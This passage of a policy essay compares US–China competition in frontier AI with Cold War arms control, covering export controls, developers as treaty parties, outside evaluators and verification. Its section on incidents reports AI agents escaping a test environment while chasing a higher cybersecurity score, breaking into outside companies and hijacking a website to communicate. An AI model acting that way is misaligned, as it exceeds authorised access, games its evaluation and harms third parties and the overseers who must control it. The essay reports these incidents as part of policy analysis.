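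The measured gap is only about six or seven months, rather than 13. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. If that is right, China stays close partly because it can learn from American models. The Soviet missile force of 1972 did not depend on American missiles in this way. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of another Chinese model, disputes that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

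Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that sanctions made their compute about 60 percent more expensive. Those estimates imply that Chinese companies got roughly a sixth as much compute.

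The two countries are harder to separate on talent, because many of America's best researchers are Chinese. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. It also reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount and Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones. But fewer researchers are now moving to the United States, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that more Chinese graduates are staying in China to work.

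### The November 2026 chip rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

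China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of them and was probably "many years behind" in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the policy, so he had reason to present it as working.

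These controls are a sign that the two countries are not equals in AI. The United States can now raise the cost of Chinese AI, whereas in 1972 it could not slow the Soviet missile programme by refusing to export a component. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

Smuggling also weakens the export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. China can also concentrate its chips on a few models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, so China could have far fewer AI services than the United States and still train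 a model close to the best.

China can retaliate as well. It has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but NDTV reported during the summit that the suspension would expire later that month.

### Europe and the states that make the chips

No country besides the United States and China comes close to building the most capable models. Mistral, a French company, is the best-known European developer. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when the best model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 139.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. Mistral has released newer models since, but Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, with data to August 2026, estimates that the United States and China still account for nearly all the computing used to train leading models. Britain has a partial claim because Google DeepMind is based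 in London, but DeepMind's parent company is American.

Other states matter because AI chips depend on them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, including Nvidia's. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If supply from any of these three countries stopped, American developers would soon run short of chips.

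This gives the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea more influence over AI than Britain and France had over SALT. They could make a limit on chips fail by selling to whoever was trying to evade it. But they could not use their position to build a leading model alone, and all three rely on American protection. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, a policy Washington pressed for. So far, the choke points have strengthened the American side more than they have created new powers.

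### Models that any state can run

A government that can't train a leading model can download one. AISI points out that developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

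Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not mean the model could break into a well-protected company. But a few months earlier, only a handful of closed models could complete the attack.

A country that only downloads models depends on developers elsewhere for the next release, and it still needs many chips to serve millions of users. Most of the leading open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, so Beijing has some control over what the rest of the world gets next. For a limit on dangerous uses, though, the number of governments and groups that can run a model matters much more than who trained it.

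### The comparison with 1970

In 1970 Britain, France and China together had a few hundred nuclear warheads, around 1 percent of the world's total. A new nuclear power needed reactors or enrichment plants, then a test, then missiles. Other countries knew about China's programme before its first bomb test, and China took another 16 years to test an ICBM over its full range. A five-year US–Soviet freeze could therefore safely leave out third countries.

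AI gives less warning because the computing needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index, well above GPT-4's score from two years earlier, and Epoch estimates that it took about a sixth as much computing to train. The computing needed therefore fell by a factor of about two and a half each year, and by more if we allow for the higher score, so we will assume a factor of three. The world's stock of AI compute also tripled in 2025, according to Epoch.

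If the leaders agreed to stop at today's level, a newcomer whose chips and methods both improved threefold a year would get nine times closer to that level each year. Starting with 1/*k* of the leader's compute, it would need log *k* / log 9 years to get there:

| Newcomer's compute, compared with the leader's | Its chips triple every year | It gets no more chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 15 months | 30 months |
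| 1/100 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 1/1,000 | 38 months | 75 months |

The 15 months in the first row are close to IFP's estimate of 13, which used a different method. The estimates are rough because they rest on one pair of models and assume that newcomers learn the better methods. They may also be too short. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from, and the same would be true of other followers. Chip controls matter for a limit because a newcomer that can't get more chips takes twice as long, as the last column shows.

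Downloading a model is faster than any of this. A state that only wants to run a capable model has recently had to wait about four to seven months for an open-weight one, however few chips it has for training. A limit that two governments put on their own developers would constrain that state only if it also covered the release of model weights, and it would not affect models already released.

### Two powers, one leader or many?

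The answer depends on what an agreement would limit:

| What one counts | Frontier AI, late 2026 | Nuclear weapons, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable systems | United States, with China some months behind | United States and Soviet Union, close to level |
| Means of production | United States dominant, but dependent on allies for chips | Each superpower could supply itself |
| Less advanced versions | Any state that can download and run them | Britain, France and China |

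Frontier AI looks most like a two-power field in the training of the best models, because no third country is near the American and Chinese developers. Even there, the United States and China are less equal than the superpowers were in 1972. The United States is the sole leader in compute and private investment. Many actors can run models about half a year behind the best, so by that measure the field has many members.

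## Private AI developers as additional parties

Counting only countries as parties leaves out the organisations that build the models. In 1972 the US and Soviet governments promised to limit weapons they owned, whereas a promise about frontier AI would cover what developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot do.

Under the standard approach in international law, governments sign the treaty, and each then passes laws that bind the companies on its territory. This works only if each government knows what its companies are doing and is willing to stop them.

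### Why missile makers were not parties

Boeing assembled the Minuteman missile, but the US government set the specifications, paid for the work and owned the result. To comply with the 1972 freeze on launchers, Washington only had to stop ordering silos.

| | Minuteman missile, 1972 | Leading American model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for it | US government | Mostly investors and customers |
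| Who owns it | US Air Force | The company |
| Who uses it | US Air Force | Up to hundreds of millions of people |
| Who decides to deploy it | President and Congress | The company, unless the government steps in |
| Who can destroy it | US Air Force | The company |

Missile makers had influence. Soviet designers and factories pushed hard for the SS-20, as Kataev recalled, but once Gorbachev agreed to scrap it, they had no missiles to withhold. The INF Treaty put Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Magna, Utah, run by a private company, Hercules. The company's rocket business depended on the Pentagon, so it was in a poor position to object.

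An AI company can keep building models during a dispute with its government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic still released its most capable models that June. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist. Having several developers gives a government more choice when it buys AI, but makes limits harder to enforce because the government has to watch all of them.

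### What the companies know

To cap training, a government would have to know how much computing each developer uses and for what. The companies hold most of that information. Anthropic considers details of its computing and training commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and offers outside evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything.

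The offer goes back to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed that evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day, 12 September, that OpenAI would match the commitment.

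Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

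OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It is narrower than Altman promised. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but saw a retreat from the September pledge. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access.

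The evaluators are the nearest thing so far to inspectors in an AI company, but the companies choose them and set their terms. Altman's promise shrank within about two months, and nobody outside OpenAI had the power to enforce it. The trade-off between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe also involves commercial secrets here. Inspecting a missile factory could reveal military secrets to Moscow, and inspecting an AI company could also reveal trade secrets to its competitors.

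### Who sets the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists, and more signed in the following days. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

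Industries rarely ask their government for a way to slow them down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the likely reason in its title. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone loses customers and investors to the others. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the players caring enough about later rounds, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which rewards being ahead now.

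The companies can't easily make a deal among themselves either, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American companies could therefore need Washington's permission to agree on a common pace, and getting Chinese companies to share it would be harder still.

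Some companies have paused on their own. Altman said that the breach of Hugging Face in July forced OpenAI to pause training. But a company that pauses on its own can resume without anyone else's agreement, and delaying a release doesn't always delay research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A pledge to withhold capabilities from the public would be of little use to Beijing, because American developers could keep using the stronger models internally.

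The companies also try to influence what Washington would offer Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, supports talks with China on AI safety but wants to keep export controls on chips. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without people in charge, but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Nvidia would like looser export controls so that it can sell more chips to China. If Washington loosened them in exchange for Chinese limits on training, it would please Nvidia but anger Anthropic, whose cooperation it would need.

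### Incidents that companies cause

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack.

Both victims were businesses, but other incidents crossed borders. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and that company officials had kept this quiet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions the hacking of an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that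 showed a loss of control.

Germany and Australia are American allies. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have seen an attack from American servers by an American company that also works with the US government, with no quick way to tell whether Washington was behind it. Soviet negotiators had a similar worry in 1970 about missiles fired by a third country. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could help, but only if the company reports the incident to its government.

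### The June suspension

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

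So Washington can take a commercial model off the market within days. Anthropic had no effective way to resist, although it called the problem narrow and complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Earlier that week, Anthropic had asked for the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models.

The order would be a crude way to enforce a treaty, though. An export control restricts foreigners' access, so it would not stop a company from training a stronger model or letting its American staff use one. Nationality is also an awkward dividing line when a company's customers and researchers come from many countries.

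### The accord of 29 September

Three months later the Trump administration took a much lighter approach. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

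The accord did not create legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not cap computing or capability. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a common testing method, and each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

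Presidents normally regulate companies, so Trump's decision to sign an agreement with them is some support for treating them as parties. But his administration had shown in June that it could give orders, and in September it chose what Trump described as self-policing. If Washington promised Beijing a limit on training, it would need the auditors' findings itself and a penalty for companies that broke the limit. OpenAI has since presented its four assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some effect.

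### Would Beijing find it easier?

Chinese developers are mostly private too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. But the Chinese state has more ways to direct them. The Communist Party sets up committees inside large private companies, and state investment funds hold 1 percent stakes that carry special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which checks their models largely for political content.

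Beijing has also acted abruptly against its largest companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin, and the following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. A Chinese AI company ordered to stop training would have little chance of fighting the order in court.

The 2023 rules, however, apply to services for the public in China. They exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so they give Beijing less information about training than its general power over companies might suggest. Local governments compete to attract AI companies and may not be eager to enforce a national limit on them. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through a government-backed industry alliance.

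Fentanyl may be the best test of how Beijing keeps a promise about private companies. After Xi made a promise to Trump in December 2018, China banned the unlicensed production and sale of all fentanyl-type drugs from May 2019. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers then sold the ingredients to Mexican cartels, which made the drug themselves. In August 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation on narcotics because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. Beijing could enforce the specific ban, but companies switched to products it didn't cover, and cooperation depended on relations with Washington. Small chemical traders are much harder to watch than a dozen AI companies with large data centres, so the comparison probably overstates how hard enforcement would be for AI.

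Open release causes a different problem, because Beijing can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Any limit would have to take effect before publication, and it would reduce the influence China gains from its open models.

Greater state control of companies also makes suspicion worse. If a Chinese company broke a limit, American officials would probably assume the Communist Party had approved it, because they believe the party controls such companies. Beijing could not plausibly blame a rogue company, but Washington could, because it has argued publicly with Anthropic.

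### Two governments or a crowd?

A defender of the two-power view can reply that the number of companies doesn't matter if governments can license them. Anthropic has proposed something similar. The Decoder reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangerous abilities before release and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw those that fail, as the US aviation regulator can with aircraft. Training licences could work the same way, with companies declaring any run above a certain size and waiting for permission, and the agency able to stop a run that broke the conditions.

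Licensing would simplify the bargaining that Waltz worried about. If five American and five Chinese developers had to reach agreement directly, there would be 45 relationships between them. If each dealt only with its own government, and the governments dealt with each other, there would be 11. But any of the ten companies could still break the limit. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten complied would be about 60 percent. In reality their decisions would not be independent, because one violation would make others more likely.

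Nationalising the developers would go further, and the United States has done something similar. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government became the sole owner of the country's fissile material and of the plants that made it, while companies such as General Electric ran the plants under contract. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence. But the government had created the nuclear industry during the war and already owned most of it, whereas investors own the AI developers, and taking them over would probably require an act of Congress. When Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so.

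A nationalised developer might also be harder to inspect. Evaluators from METR can work inside Anthropic because it is a company with public customers and a reputation to protect. If the US government owned Anthropic's models, it would probably classify much of what METR now sees, and Beijing would be more likely to treat each new model as a weapon.

The pledges, refusals and incidents support the opposite view, that companies make the field multipolar in practice. But for Waltz, a great power must be able to look after itself, and Anthropic could not keep its product on sale for a week against the government's wishes. The companies are more like West Germany in 1963 than a third superpower. West Germany depended on the United States but still won concessions for accepting the test ban. Washington might similarly have to win over the companies with subsidies, antitrust protection or exemptions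 for the research they value most, and those exemptions could mean that a limit restrains little.

Amodei rejects self-regulation as a complete solution in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi suspects that a reluctant company could easily game the risk reports and audits Amodei proposes. If that is right, a licence would need inspectors who do not depend on the company for access.

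### The chemical industry's precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that governments can open private companies to international inspection. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts report them to a national authority. The authority passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit some of the plants. Phosgene, for example, is a raw material for plastics that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of it a year is open to inspection. The rules let the host protect trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

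American chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. They did not sell chemical weapons and did not want to be associated with them. They also stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out, because members cannot trade some chemicals with non-members. An AI agreement could copy this by denying chips or cloud services to companies in countries that did not join.

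The convention's inspections are modest, though. The organisation has typically visited about 240 industrial sites a year, out of several thousand. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has, and American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards.

The larger difference is that the convention bans something chemical companies did not want to make. A limit on frontier AI would restrict AI companies' core product, so they would have much more reason to resist it. The drug industry may be a closer comparison. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of visits to biological facilities under the Biological Weapons Convention, after American drug and biotechnology companies objected that the visits could expose trade secrets. Officials also doubted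 that the visits would catch cheaters.

AI companies have secrets as valuable as those of drug companies, but their largest data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without seeing model architecture, which Anthropic keeps secret even from METR. They could not tell from the count whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

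## What each explanation predicts for the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and the two governments have agreed on several small steps since. That gives us a short record to compare with the explanations for SALT I and the INF Treaty, each of which implies something different about AI:

| Explanation | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
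|---|---|---|
| Two dominant powers | Washington and Beijing make a deal, then press it on other countries | A wider group agrees first, or the two never try to bind anyone else |
| Relative gains | Warning channels and declarations, but no limits | A binding cap while the rivalry is intense |
| Parity and verification | No limits while one side leads and nobody can count training runs | A cap that one side accepts from far behind or cannot check |
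| Domestic politics | An agreement after a public shock, on terms that protect each side's lead | A shock that brings no agreement, or a leader who gives up an advantage |
| New ideas | Leaders who see a shared danger make the first concessions | Leaders who describe the danger but concede nothing |

The relative-gains explanation predicts that two governments that watch each other's gains closely can still set up hotlines, which help both about equally, while turning down caps that help one side more. In the earlier example, *r* is the weight a government puts on its rival's gains. A limit was worth 4 to one side and 2 to the other, and an arms race was worth 1 to each. The side getting 2 preferred the arms race once *r* passed one third, because 2 − 4*r* was then less than 1 − *r*. Now suppose a warning channel is worth 1 to each country and having no channel is worth 0. Each government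 then values the channel at 1 − *r*, which is positive whenever *r* is below 1.

A cap on AI would probably help one side more, because the United States is ahead. A freeze at today's levels would keep China in second place, just as the 1964 proposal would have kept the Soviet Union second. A common ceiling above today's American level would let China catch up.

### Four steps since 2024

At their summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

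On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment required little of either government, since the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and China had shown no sign of wanting a machine to decide.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to continue the dialogue and open a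 channel for AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The American and Chinese accounts of these two summits differ in places:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | A dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November |
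| Incidents, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Military use, November | Humans involved in any military decision, and no autonomy in major military actions | No specific military rule, only that AI should stay under human control |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the official Chinese news agency kept calling it AI in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). This probably matters less than the fact that the White House has not explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The July breach of Hugging Face might not qualify, because the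 attackers and the victims were both American. Two months later, The Straits Times reported from Shenzhen, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" an incident channel, which is weaker than the White House's version.

The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. The Straits Times quoted Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone's selection of a truck to hit is a military decision but hardly a major one, so the first rule covers it and the second may not. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

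Beijing has not confirmed either rule. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The governments' written statements after the talks included no such military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

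Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz. He was speaking about AI in general, and perhaps not about Bessent's military rule, but his answer makes it less likely that the two leaders agreed on what "involved" means.

### Has the dialogue met?

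China's Commerce Ministry called the September talks with the United States in New York the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November. As of early December, it is unclear whether that meeting took place.

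On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Putting the dialogue under the trade talks gives it a regular schedule and senior officials to run it. It may also make the dialogue easier to suspend in a quarrel over tariffs or chips, much as China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

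Military officials have their own channels. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They have not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because officials in Washington disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

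### How the predictions have done

The two-power explanation is half right so far. Washington and Beijing have dealt with each other directly, and Bessent's talk of the "No. 1 and the No. 2" suggests he sees the field as theirs. But they have not tried to impose joint rules on anyone else. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China favours a role for the United Nations and has issued a joint statement with the Netherlands backing multilateral rules on military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Neither the United States nor China joined the 35 countries that endorsed a declaration on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

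The most natural joint rule would keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to do with nuclear weapons. But most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban on releasing them would hurt China much more than the United States.

The relative-gains prediction fits what has happened, since there are channels and declarations but no limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, had already complained that the United States was calling for cooperation while restricting exports. Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition.

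But a government that did not want limits would behave in the same way. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and neither government has publicly proposed a cap on training that the other could reject. Better evidence would be an objection to a specific gap, like Dobrynin's complaint in 1970 about unequal bomber numbers.

The parity and verification explanation also predicts no limits, so we can't use their absence to tell which of the two is right. However, better monitoring should make Washington and Beijing more interested in a cap if verification is the obstacle, but would not help much if the obstacle is fear of the other's gains.

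China has refused to sign a launch-notice agreement with the United States, but it agreed to a channel for AI incidents even though it was the weaker country in AI too. Being weaker therefore doesn't by itself make China avoid risk-reduction measures. One possible reason it accepted the channel is that a country can report an AI incident without revealing where it keeps anything, and can choose what to report because there is no agreed definition of an incident.

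The timing seems to fit the domestic politics explanation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Bessent's team proposed the alert system two months later. Trump agreed to it but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance matches the prediction that leaders shape agreements to protect an advantage. But the breach may not have been the cause. Both governments also needed results to announce at a state visit, and an incident channel is an easy one to produce, like the accidental-war agreement that Kissinger offered Dobrynin in 1971 to show progress.

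Trump is also under less pressure than Nixon was. In 1969 senators could threaten Safeguard by refusing to fund it. Investors pay for frontier AI models, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop one, and the president could veto it. Some members want to try, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development.

New ideas have had little visible effect on either president. Xi talks about human control, and Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", but neither has given up anything comparable to the Oka missile. Company leaders have moved first, as Dario Amodei did when he opened Anthropic to outside evaluators.

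The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a closer parallel to the scientists who influenced Gorbachev. Since 2023 they have brought together researchers such as the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. If Risse-Kappen was right about the Soviet Union, such ideas could affect Chinese policy quickly once Xi wanted them, but hardly at all until then.

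### Nine years from the hotline to SALT I

All the steps since 2024 are risk-reduction measures. Neither government has accepted a cap on chips, data centres, training or the abilities of its models. The Shenzhen understanding is so far a declaration that one of the governments has described on television, but it could become a limit if both wrote down which weapons it banned.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline eight months later, in June 1963, and signed SALT I almost nine years after that. Johnson and Kosygin used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, so it was useful well before the two countries limited their arsenals. But the changes that most scholars think made SALT possible, such as the growth of the Soviet missile force and better satellite coverage,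 did not depend on it. India and Pakistan have had hotlines for decades without capping their arsenals.

An AI incident channel is therefore worth having, but it is weak evidence that limits will follow. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a more modest case for such contacts, arguing that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong.

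### What each side could check

In 1972 the superpowers limited silos because satellites could count them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large data centre. To see how large, suppose an advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages during training, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. A training run lasting 90 days would then need:

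| Calculations in the run | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (a threshold in the EU's AI Act) | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ (a threshold in California's 2025 AI law) | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | About 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A 450-megawatt site uses as much electricity as a mid-sized power station produces, and its cooling equipment and substations would be hard to miss in satellite images. A 4.5-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

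But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today would take roughly 10²⁶ in two years, and its data centre would be much easier to overlook. MIRVs undermined the 1972 limits in a similar way, and in 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about what they would mean. Developers can also split a training run between sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023.

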